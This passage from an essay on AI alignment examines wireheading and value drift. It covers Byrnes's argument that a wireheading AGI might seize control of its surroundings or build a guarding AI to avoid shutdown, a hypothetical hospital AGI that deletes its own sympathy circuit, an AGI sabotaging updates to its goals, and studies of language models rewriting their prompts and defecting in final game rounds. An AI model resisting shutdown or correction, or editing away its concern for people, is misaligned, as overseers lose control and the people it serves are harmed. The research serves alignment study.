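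A few people have had similar devices. The psychiatrist Robert Heath reported in 1972 on a young man, known as B-19, who pressed his button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when Heath's team took it away. Heath was trying to make him heterosexual, and the case is now notorious. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose electrode, implanted to treat chronic pain, also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the device, but soon demanded it back.

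She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and hers is the most worrying case for social instincts because she neglected her family. But two patients can't show how most people would react. It is also unclear how much they enjoyed the stimulation. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that it may have produced a strong urge to press the button without much pleasure.

### Dopamine drugs

Drugs for Parkinson's disease provide better evidence, since many more people have taken them. The disease kills cells that make dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and to learn which actions lead to reward. Drugs called dopamine agonists imitate dopamine and help patients move, but they also stimulate the brain's reward pathways. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) links this stimulation to compulsive gambling, sex, shopping and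 eating.

The largest of the studies here is by Weintraub, Koester and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, and covers 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. MDedge reported the results when the researchers first presented them:

| Current disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Sexual behavior | 4.4% | 1.7% |
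| Buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

If the drugs caused the whole difference, they caused a disorder in about one in ten patients who took them. The study can't establish that, because doctors chose who got the drugs. A manufacturer also supported the study, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. But *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, with 15.4 percent of agonist users affected and 6.9 percent of other patients. The disorders also became more common among the users over two years.

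Two other findings suggest that the drugs are at least partly responsible. In a Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, the risk increased with the dose. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that most of these behaviors were less common among people who had stopped taking agonists than among those still taking them.

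Nobody knows exactly how common the disorders are. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 2.6 to 34.8 percent for Parkinson's patients, and about 45 percent of PRISM survey respondents reported at least one such behavior. Much of the variation probably comes from differences in what researchers count.

The patients didn't choose these effects, and most of those who took agonists didn't develop a disorder. Those who developed one mostly pursued ordinary pleasures to excess, rather than losing interest in everything except reward. The closest parallel to wireheading is addiction to the medication itself, which *Neuropsychiatric Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* describes. Martins and colleagues say that the disorders can cause trouble with the law and at home, but a patient who gambles away his family's savings may still love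 his family. These studies counted compulsive behavior and didn't measure affection.

### Weak and strong wireheading drives

Byrnes distinguishes a *weak wireheading drive*, which makes an agent want more reward, other things being equal, from a *strong wireheading drive*, which would make it do anything to get more. In people, he roughly equates the drive with wanting to feel good. Almost everyone wants to feel good but also cares about other things, so he thinks humans have only the weak drive. He expects the same of a brain-like AGI.

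His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A brain-like AGI can want only things that it has a concept of.
2. A concept comes to seem good when the AGI's learning algorithm credits it with a reward.
3. The algorithm credits whatever thought was active when the reward arrived, and this is often a thought about the world, such as "my friend is all right again".
4. The AGI judges a plan by how good the concepts in it seem now, which can differ from how much reward the plan would actually produce.
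5. So the AGI will want many things besides reward, and will weigh them against it.

Byrnes considers the strong drive trivially easy to avoid, because it would arise only if the algorithm had never credited anything except reward itself. The weak drive is much harder to avoid, presumably because an AGI that understands itself will notice how often good things come with a reward. He imagines that engineers might find the concept of reward inside the AGI and disconnect it, but he has not worked out a method.

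Byrnes illustrates the fourth step with the example of cocaine, which he has never taken. He knows it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels more or less neutral when he imagines taking it. Reading neuroscience papers doesn't change his desires much, but taking cocaine would change them a great deal, which is how people get addicted.

In a second example, an agent gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on a wall. The agent will probably come to want the button pressed, and it may seize control of the button. But it won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire, even if it understands the wiring perfectly. By its present values, that would wreck the thing it likes best and leave it not caring about the button. The hedonistic agent, by contrast, judges the future by whatever goals it will have then.

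One commenter finds this too delicate, arguing that a very dumb agent would be happy to watch videos of the button, a smarter one would want the real button, and a slightly smarter one might care about the wire. Byrnes replies that the agent would get no reward after watching a video and so would learn that it wasn't the real thing. As for the wire, he says he is fairly smart himself and still doesn't want to take addictive drugs.

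Herd and colleagues object more persuasively that someone who has never tried wireheading has still tried other new pleasures and liked many of them. The idea of a new, easy source of pleasure may therefore already appeal to her, and imagining the device could tempt her before she has used it. Cocaine addicts, for example, had some reason to take their first dose before they knew how it felt. The weak drive may therefore be stronger in some minds than Byrnes's example suggests, though this doesn't make it a strong drive in his sense.

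Byrnes agrees that wireheading once could be enough to change what an AGI wants. Its learning algorithm would attribute an enormous reward to the act, and the AGI would want to do it again. An AGI could presumably wirehead for the first time by accident while testing its own code, or out of curiosity.

Byrnes thinks a wireheading AGI could be dangerous even if wireheading would leave it passive, because it would make its plans beforehand. It would expect people to find it, shut it down and repair the fault. A better plan would be to seize control of its surroundings first, or to build a second AI to guard it.

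He also describes a dilemma for designers in *The technical alignment problem*, a post he revised in January 2026. If an AGI's desires came to predict reward perfectly, it would find wireheading extremely attractive, because wireheading produces the most reward. If its desires predict reward imperfectly, it doesn't quite want what its designers rewarded. He suggests judging each change in the AGI's desires by whether it brings them closer to what the designers intended, even if it makes them predict reward less accurately. Nobody has yet worked out how to prevent the one change that would make wireheading seem good.

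### Wei Dai on reasons that may run out

Wei Dai finds it plausible that people will want to wirehead after enough reflection. He includes more complicated versions than a literal wire, such as virtual reality with artificial friends. He treats wireheading as the default unless there is a reason to avoid it, and he currently has two. He isn't sure what is valuable, so he might later discover a good reason not to wirehead. Doing it now would also be wasteful, because he could have more and better wireheading if he waited until he had more resources and security.

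Both reasons could disappear if people finished thinking about what is valuable without finding an objection to wireheading, and became as rich and safe as they could usefully be.

Dai and Byrnes start from opposite defaults. On Byrnes's account, someone who loves her daughter already has a reason not to wirehead, and getting richer wouldn't remove it. Dai's two reasons don't include this one. Her reason would disappear only if reflection changed her love for her daughter, or if she could wirehead without making her daughter worse off.

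The second possibility is a problem for the idea that a weak drive is safe. A weak drive can still decide what an AGI does when other things are equal, and great wealth and security might make them equal. An AGI that cared about people might set up a reliable successor to look after them and then retire into permanent bliss. If the successor was reliable, nobody would be harmed. But the AGI would have a motive to decide that the successor was good enough, and it wouldn't be paying attention afterward if it was wrong.

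Dai adds that even if wireheading is right for humans, people shouldn't hand the universe to AGIs that would use it to wirehead themselves. The AGIs would be following the same principle as people, but only the AGIs would experience the bliss.

### Deleting the circuit for sympathy

An AGI with Sympathy Reward would find a person's suffering unpleasant. It could stop the unpleasantness by helping the person, by turning its attention elsewhere, as people often do, or by deleting the circuit that makes the suffering unpleasant. Deletion would be a narrow kind of wireheading, because it would improve the AGI's reward without helping the person.

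Suppose an AGI that looks after hospital patients could delete its sympathy. This would spare it a lot of distress, and because it wants to feel better, it might value that relief at 3. But it knows it would neglect the patients afterward, and because it cares about them now, it might count the deletion as a loss of 8 and refuse.

One busy night it stops watching the video from a room where a man is dying in pain, since it can do little for him. It feels better, and it learns that looking away works. Suppose that every such episode weakens its concern for patients by 10 percent:

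| Episodes of looking away | Loss from deletion | Relief from deletion | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 3 | Refuses |
| 5 | 4.7 | 3 | Refuses |
| 9 | 3.1 | 3 | Refuses |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3 | Deletes |

After the tenth episode, the AGI deletes the circuit. It never made a false prediction or valued reward above everything else. It always judged deletion by what it cared about at the time, as Byrnes expects, but what it cared about had changed by the tenth episode.

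The result depends heavily on the assumption that the relief stays at 3 while the concern fades. This could happen if the innate circuit kept making every overheard cry as painful as before, while the AGI's learned concern for the person crying wore away. If the distress faded at the same rate as the concern, the relief would always be worth three-eighths of the loss, and the AGI would never delete anything.

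The example also assumes that nothing restores the concern. If the AGI alternated between looking away and helping, and helping raised its concern by 10 percent each time, it would hold out until the 89th time it looked away. If helping raised it by a little over 11 percent, it would hold out indefinitely. A hospital where the AGI could usually help would therefore be much safer than one where it mostly watched people suffer.

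Finally, the AGI doesn't foresee where its evasions will lead. If it did, its concern for its patients would give it a reason to refuse the first one, unless it valued a moment's relief more than avoiding the eventual harm to them. It might easily miss the pattern, because looking away doesn't feel like self-modification and requires no access to code. Byrnes thinks people can already manipulate their own desires a little by thinking the right thoughts at the right time, much as he can make himself cry by imagining kittens shivering in cold rain.

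Deletion might also take effect faster than an unrewarded desire fades. Byrnes recommends that designers track separately how much each innate drive contributes to a plan's appeal, and combine the contributions by a simple rule, such as a weighted average. People could then redirect the AGI immediately by changing the weights. He compares this to nausea, which immediately makes the thought of cake unpleasant. But if the AGI gained access to the weights, it could set the one for sympathy to zero, and every plan would immediately lose any appeal that came from sympathy.

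### What pride could add

Pride could protect the sympathy circuit even after concern had weakened. If the hospital AGI thinks of itself as caring, it would be ashamed to become something without sympathy. If that shame adds a constant loss of 4, the total loss from deleting the circuit never falls below 4, so a relief of 3 would never outweigh it. Pride could also act earlier, by making the AGI ashamed to stop watching the dying man.

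But the pride has to last. If it also faded by 10 percent with each episode, the AGI would delete the circuit after 14 episodes instead of 10. The pride could fade if the AGI began to admire calm professionals who don't let patients upset them. The AGI could also stay proud of being caring while forgetting how often it looked away.

Approval Reward might become a target for wireheading. Dai asks Byrnes what stops a group of people from simply admiring one another as much as possible. Byrnes answers that admiration is most rewarding when it comes from someone who feels important, meaning that interactions with them feel high-stakes. In his example, if Zoe will admire him whatever he does, he starts to take her for granted and wants to impress somebody else. He adds that people also have other desires, so two friends will find it hard to defer to each other all the time if one wants to talk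 about trains and the other about dinosaurs.

An AGI might create admirers with no competing interests, and perhaps alter the part of itself that gets bored with them. It could then feel proud without being kind to anyone. Designers who wanted pride to protect the AGI's sympathy for others would therefore have to preserve its tendency to get bored with easy admiration, even though that tendency might look like a flaw.

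### Four ways for goals to change

Herd and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an agent's goals can change, and find that protecting against one tends to increase the risk of another:

| Kind of change | Example | Possible protection | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Motivation drift*: the agent comes to want different things | Someone learns to like mushrooms | Fix the goals in code, and don't let anything else become a goal by association | Designers must define the goals precisely, and new concepts can distort them |
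| *Representation drift*: the agent understands the world differently, so the same goal applies to different things | Someone decides that cows count as pets and deserve protection | Let value spread to many related concepts, as it does in people | Motivation drift returns, and hacking gets easier |
| *Motivation hacking*: the agent deliberately changes what it wants | An AGI rewrites its reward system | Predict each action's results and judge them by present goals | The predictions may take far too much computing |
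| *Representation hacking*: the agent deliberately changes its picture of the world so that its goals seem satisfied | An AGI that values rabbits simulates them instead of looking after real ones | Define goals so that simulations can't satisfy them | Such goals are very hard to define |

Herd and colleagues count the last two as forms of wireheading. The hospital AGI goes through three of the four. Switching off the video resembles representation hacking, because it makes the ward seem to contain less suffering. The loss of concern is motivation drift, and the deletion is motivation hacking. The protection against hacking in the third row wouldn't have helped, because the AGI did judge the deletion by its present goals.

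Human values can outlast the beliefs that produced them, which is encouraging for a human-like design. A Christian who helps the poor because God commands it may lose his faith and keep helping them. Herd and colleagues think this happens because helping the poor has come to seem good in itself, through its long association with pleasing God. An AGI might similarly keep caring about people after the idea that first made it care stops making sense to it. But the same process can make people so absorbed in stamp collecting that they ignore hungry neighbors.

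People's desires also seem to give them some protection against representation hacking. Byrnes imagines a mathematician who longs to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He expects her to refuse a pill that would give her a false memory of having proved it, because when she imagines taking it, she doesn't picture the understanding and admiration she wants. For the same reason, an AGI that wanted a patient to recover might refuse a false belief that he had recovered. Herd and colleagues are less confident, and point to the popularity of video games as weak evidence that people enjoy simulated success.

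For motivation hacking, they suggest a compromise in which an AGI uses quick, learned impressions of value to decide what to think about, and makes full predictions only for actions, such as editing its reward system. This would take much less computation than predicting the results of every thought. However, it wouldn't prevent the hospital AGI's failure, because turning attention away from someone is a decision about what to think about.

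Designers face a choice between fixed goals, which new concepts may distort, and human-like motives, which may drift or be open to hacking. Herd and colleagues don't claim to know which is safer. They think human-like designs may arrive sooner, since the brain is the only working example of general intelligence. They also think most people are arguably benevolent enough to use great power fairly well, but this is doubtful given how much people's kindness depends on whom they admire.

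### Whether to keep updating gut reactions

In 2026, Byrnes described much the same choice in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, calling his version the *visceral reaction updating dilemma*. Some system labels what happens as good or bad, or as honest or dishonest. An AGI learns gut reactions from these labels, and the reactions influence what it wants. At some point, the designers have to decide whether the AGI should keep learning from new labels.

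If it does, it will eventually encounter situations where the labels don't match what the designers meant. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that pursuing a measure of something can defeat the purpose of measuring it. Byrnes tells of a Soviet shoe factory that got a bonus for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny ones. If an AGI's labels depended on smiling faces, and someone invented artificial faces that never stopped smiling, further learning would teach the AGI to love the artificial faces.

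If the AGI stops learning from labels, its gut reactions stay the same while its understanding changes. Programmers might find the concept of human pain inside a young AGI and attach a bad feeling to it. Years later, the AGI might think about people in quite different terms and hardly use that concept. The bad feeling would still be attached to the concept, but it would apply to little of the AGI's thinking about people.

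Freezing an AGI's gut reactions also wouldn't make it kind. Byrnes says he used to connect frozen gut reactions with ordinary human decency, but now thinks this was a mistake. By itself, freezing produces things like phobias and risk aversion. Kindness depends on having rewarded the right thing beforehand.

It is also unclear who would supply honest labels to a superintelligence. The pessimist in one of Byrnes's dialogues says that people need occasional real approval and real embarrassment to stay decent, and tend to behave badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist answers that Lee Kuan Yew had great power in Singapore for 30 years and "stayed pretty sane and humble". Not everyone will accept that description, and Lee still had to deal with voters and colleagues. An AGI that could manipulate everyone who judged it might get only praise, and further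 learning would then teach it that whatever it did was good.

### Whether to lock in present values

The value drift dilemma, which Parfit's nobleman also faced, is a choice between locking in present values and letting them change unpredictably. Insofar as designers have to choose, Byrnes leans toward letting values change in this dilemma and toward continuing to update gut reactions in the other.

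He says he used to repeatedly reject one plan because of one side of a dilemma, then reject another because of the other side. This felt like proof that no good solution existed. He now thinks this was a bad argument, because both dilemmas would apply to the future of humanity even if AGI were impossible. The options he leans toward are also the ones people already live with.

This is a good reason not to give up, but a weaker reason for optimism. Humans have lived with changing values, but could not edit the drives behind them. An AGI that could edit its drives might change much further and faster, and nothing in human history shows where that would lead.

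Byrnes's second reason is that an AGI can use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. This should work as long as it still has those values when it looks ahead. The hospital AGI would have protected its concern for patients at the beginning, when that concern was worth 8, but after ten evasions it no longer had enough reason to.

He also hopes to postpone part of the problem. He currently favors an AGI that mainly tries to understand the dangers of superintelligence and tells people what it finds, even when they don't want to hear it. Because it would advise people instead of remaking the world, some of the most disorienting technologies would arrive only after it had started to think about them. This wouldn't postpone the whole problem, since he suspects that philosophy alone could severely disrupt an AGI's concepts.

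An AGI that wanted to protect its current goals would have a reason to lock them in by sabotaging further updates, even if its designers wanted those updates to continue. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes a "terrifying handoff" during training. At first, the AGI's motives are random, but it is too incompetent to interfere with the process that changes them. Later it will be able to interfere, and by then it must want the process to continue, or want to change it only in ways that people would endorse. Byrnes would love to make interference impossible even for a highly intelligent AGI, but he doesn't think that is realistic.

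## Language models that revise their own instructions

Researchers can let a language model rewrite its own instructions and see which values it keeps. This is indirect evidence about how an AGI would edit the drives behind its kindness, which nobody can observe yet. Language models learn humanlike attitudes from text and from further training by their developers, and nobody has given them anything like Sympathy Reward, so a model that stayed kind through many revisions would be little evidence that an innate drive would survive them. But language models are artificial systems that can reason about their values at length and then act on the result, and researchers can repeat the process many times with the same model, which they can't do with a person.

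### Six models and 54 runs

Companies usually give a language model a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that it reads before each conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models write their own. Each model started with an empty prompt. It drafted a new version, tested the draft in conversations with a copy of itself, and adopted or rejected it. If it adopted the draft, it left a note for its successor and the process began again. It could also end the run by declaring that no further change was worthwhile.

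The models worked under three sets of instructions. One gave them no goal and told them they could do whatever they liked with the tools, including nothing. Another told them to make themselves happier, and the last told them to make themselves better, whatever they took that to mean. Each model had three runs under each set, or 54 runs in all, normally with a limit of 20 revisions. The table counts the runs in which a model chose to stop:

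| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 9 |

The two Claude models stopped after about three revisions on average. They also rejected their own drafts much more often. Opus rejected 72 percent, while GPT-4o rejected under 4 percent.

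Stopping early limits value drift because each revision could lose something, but it isn't the same as goal preservation. Gandhi refuses the murder pill because he foresees what it would lead him to do, whereas Opus typically stopped because its tests had found no clear faults to fix. An AGI that stopped for that reason would presumably start again as soon as it found an edit that looked useful, such as reducing its sympathy to work faster.

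Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue past the limit to see whether the model would stop. It was still revising its prompt after 101 revisions. For most of the run the prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words, but about 30 percent of the distinct words were new each time. The fiftieth version, which GPT-4o called a "remarkable evolution", kept the eight sections of the forty-ninth and swapped some of the adjectives, such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded".

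Stroganov tested whether such revisions changed anything by generating answers to the models' own test questions under the old and new prompts. The same model then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it, and a choice counted only if the model made it again when the answers were swapped. GPT-4o showed no consistent preference in any of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from its older prompt in 8 of 18 comparisons and the one from its newer prompt in only 3, mostly because its revisions had made it wordier. Opus preferred the answer from its newer prompt in 7 of 10, but most of those preferences came from its first revision, when the older prompt was empty.

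The models also trusted their own tests too much. They wrote 631 notes and explanations in the runs that aimed at improvement, and in none of these did they consider that a single test conversation might be misleading. Here this led to some long-winded answers. An AGI with the same habit could damage its concern for people and sincerely report an improvement.

### Values that recurred

Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared as values in most runs of every model. They were present from the first revision and persisted through the run of 101 revisions. Helpfulness also appeared in most runs of every model except GPT-4o, which expressed it in only four of nine. Stroganov also searched the 134 prompts that models wrote without a goal and found no words related to manipulation, enslavement, seizing power or similar themes.

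This is mildly reassuring, but compassion isn't among the three. Care and empathy were characteristic of GPT-4o, and the other models mentioned them noticeably less. In one run aimed at happiness, Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Someone could live by that prompt without caring whether anyone suffered. Sonnet probably didn't become callous, since it still had its training and its tests found no loss of ability at eight words. But the prompt shows that a statement of values may reveal little about concern for others.

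The values may also have lasted because the models' *weights*, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how a model responds, never changed during the experiment. The same network wrote every prompt from first to last, so the wording might change each time, but a change in the underlying values would be surprising. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt, each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than they resembled the other models' answers. An AGI that edited its reward function would be changing the system that writes the prompts.

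Even the wording was less stable than the summary suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped all its vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. The Claude models did this mainly by shortening their prompts, and GPT-4o and Gemini by constantly replacing one set of terms with another.

### How the models wrote about people

After removing repeated sentences, Stroganov counted 2,131 that mentioned "the user", the person a model is serving, and 187 that mentioned humans or people in general.

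When the models mentioned humans, they described them in different roles. The Claude models tended to describe a partner whose autonomy they should respect. Grok-4 wrote about a mission to advance science and civilization for humanity's benefit. GPT-5.1 wrote about people it should protect from harm, and sometimes mentioned persons only to say that it wasn't one. GPT-4o and Gemini hardly mentioned humans and mostly treated users as a source of requests.

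Of these attitudes, the Claude models' is the closest to what Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would produce in an AGI. An AGI with Grok's attitude might improve humanity without asking people first. GPT-5.1's attitude is closer to Strawson's objective attitude, which involves conscientiously looking after people and managing them. But these attitudes are only ways of phrasing a prompt, and the counts combine early and late revisions, so they can't show that a model's attitude changed over successive revisions.

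The instructions made a larger difference. On average across the models, the user appeared in 99 percent of prompts when the goal was improvement, 72 percent when there was no goal, and 31 percent when the goal was happiness. With the happiness goal, the figure was below 10 percent for the Claude models, Grok and GPT-4o. References to humans in general stayed at about the same rate.

Models told to increase their own happiness, not the user's, thus usually removed the user from their instructions. This looks like a mild version of the AGI that retires into bliss and leaves people to a successor, but the models may simply have been doing what they were told. The runs without a goal better show what models do when left alone, and in those runs most prompts kept the user.

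These results have serious limits. The experiment had only three runs under each set of instructions. The six models came out between mid-2024 and late 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models studied, classified the values and the descriptions of people, and Claude also helped write the paper, which Stroganov acknowledges as a possible source of bias. Above all, the experiment mostly measured the content of the prompts. Apart from the comparison of answers, it didn't test how the models behave, and it never put them in situations where honesty or kindness would disadvantage them.

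### Step-by-step reasoning in economic games

In economic games, kindness costs the player money. The human experiments on fast and slow decisions gave little reason to think that deliberation alone makes people selfish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) examines whether it makes language models selfish.

Their main test was a version of the public goods game from those experiments. Each of the four players had 100 points and could contribute either all of them or none. A contributor again got back only half of what she put in.

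GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33 percent. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and answer again cut its contributions by about 58 percent.

They then compared four pairs of models, each consisting of an ordinary model and one from the same company that reasons step by step before answering. Besides the public goods game, the models played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can give 100 points to the other, who receives 200, and the dictator game, in which the model decides how much of 100 points to give to a partner who has none. Each model played each game 100 times:

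| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma: gave | Public goods: contributed | Dictator game: average share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash → Flash-Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

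The reasoning version gave less in every case, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude's drop was small in the first two games, and DeepSeek's ordinary model already barely cooperated.

The reasoning models also did less to uphold norms in some games. In 98 percent of trials, GPT-4o paid to punish a player who had taken points from someone else, compared with 59 percent for o1. When Li and Shirado mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups that played ten rounds, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding on them, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. Groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

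It isn't clear that the reasoning models cared less about anyone. No person gained or lost by their choices, and a model reasoning at length about a game with points may conclude that the correct answer is the textbook one, to keep the points. In one trial, GPT-4o's last step of reasoning was to consider uncertainty and ensure its self-interest, although the prompt hadn't told it to be selfish. In what they acknowledge is speculation, Li and Shirado suggest that developers train models to be agreeable, while reasoning techniques partly descend from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss.

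### Newer models

In 2026 two larger studies found no general decline in cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer was a better predictor of its rate than whether it was a reasoning model. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time and its thinking version 26.5 percent. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were within a percentage point of each other. These pairs are more closely matched than Li and Shirado's, but the ordinary versions also wrote some text while deciding, so they may have been reasoning too.

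de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared three older models with three newer ones that reason, in a prisoner's dilemma lasting 20 rounds. The older models cooperated between 43 and 57 percent of the time on average and the newer ones between 52 and 57 percent. The newer ones were highly selective, cooperating 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with exploitative ones. Since the two groups differ in their training and much else, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

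De Melo and colleagues also used a game in which cooperating always earns a player more, whatever the other player does. The older models cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, while the newer ones always did. So the older models often failed to work out what their choices would earn, and similar mistakes may partly explain GPT-4o's near-perfect generosity in Li and Shirado's games. If so, reasoning reduced that generosity partly by correcting mistakes, and it could weaken any other kindness that depends on them.

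The last round of a repeated game is especially informative because nobody can retaliate afterward. A player in that round is in a similar position, on a smaller scale, to an AGI that knows nobody will ever detect its lie. Affonso reports that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round of ten but never in the tenth, when Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners in the final round, and GPT-5.2 never did. Gemini 3's choice depended partly on the partner's reputation.

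Two models can therefore look equally kind for nine rounds even if only one would stay kind when it could no longer be punished. Affonso thinks the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but grants that they may just not tend to work out what the final round implies. The most capable models in his study played each combination of game and opponent only once, so their percentages are rough.

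### Stated values and the advice models give

Games are an artificial way to measure kindness, and people mostly ask language models for advice. For *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) wrote 4,941 personal dilemmas and asked models which of ten values, such as benevolence, security and power, a good answer should encourage or discourage. The models then answered the dilemmas, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning, and another model judged which values each answer supported.

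Rakshit and colleagues scored the match between a model's stated values and its advice from 0 to 1, where random guessing would score about 0.3. On 500 dilemmas, reasoning lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.42 for GPT-4o, from 0.48 to 0.43 for a Llama model and from 0.44 to 0.40 for a Qwen model. It raised the score from 0.48 to 0.50 for Gemini-3-Flash.

These changes are small, and the low scores under both conditions matter more. GPT-4o often said that its advice should encourage benevolence, yet its score for benevolence was close to chance. This is less serious than it sounds, because advice that didn't mention a value counted as neutral toward it, so a sensible answer about changing jobs could lose marks for leaving out benevolence. The score also gives equal weight to rare and common verdicts, so it can be low even for a value that a model nearly always endorses.

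The reasoning didn't make the models selfish, either. When power or achievement came up in GPT-4o's reasoning, they were usually missing from its answer, while concern for security and for people in general was more likely to carry over. Rakshit and colleagues got the best match by having a second system check and rewrite the final answer, which worked better than correcting the reasoning beforehand. An AGI's designers might likewise learn more by checking what it does than by reading its reasoning about its values.

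### Changes through training and memory

Training changes a model's weights, which Stroganov's models couldn't modify. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small Llama and Qwen models through training and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. They define a model's values as the positions it takes on such questions, which are quite different from compassion.

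Most of the change came early, when the models were learning to imitate example answers. When one Llama model trained on conversations between people and a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of the imitation stage. The same model became more supportive of immigration when it trained on a different set of examples.

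In the next stage, developers usually train a model to favor answers that people preferred over ones they rejected. Bhatia and colleagues found that this usually changed a model's existing positions little, though with one method, support for action on climate change rose by 27 points. They attribute the usually small effect to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers express almost the same values. When they built a dataset in which the two kinds of answer clearly disagreed, the models' positions did shift, so the usual stability came partly from the training data.

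How much a model remembers can also change its behavior, without further training. *The Memory Curse* (2026), a paper on how longer recall erodes cooperation between language-model agents, varied how much history each agent could see. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the history length. But in another game, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 100 percent of the time with no history, 0.2 percent with a history length of one, and 99.3 percent with a length of three. These agents didn't choose what to remember, but an agent that could edit its own memory might change how it treated others without changing anything written about its values.

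### Why both findings can be true

Stroganov found that stated values lasted through self-revision, with GPT-4o's staying much the same over 101 revisions. Li and Shirado found that reasoning reduced cooperation. In their experiment, the same model stopped contributing in most trials when it had to reason through 15 steps.

These results are compatible, because a player can be honest, clear and curious without sharing. She can keep her points and truthfully explain why. Even a model that had written "be generous" into its prompt might decide that generosity didn't apply to a game with strangers, much as Himmler's officers could be loyal and decent among themselves.

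The experiments also put different amounts of pressure on the models. Nobody offered GPT-4o anything for dropping honesty from its prompt, so it gave up nothing by keeping it. In the public goods game, a model lost 50 points each time it contributed, and reasoning drew attention to that loss. Bhatia and colleagues saw something similar in training, where values stayed the same until there was pressure to change them.

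A sharper test would combine the two by having the model play Li and Shirado's games, with a known final round, under the first and last prompts from each of Stroganov's runs. If GPT-4o contributed about as often under its 101st prompt as under its first, the revisions had at least not made it less generous. If it contributed much less, it had become less kind even though its description of itself had stayed the same. Researchers could use the same games to test the runs that aimed at happiness, in which most models had stopped mentioning the people they serve.
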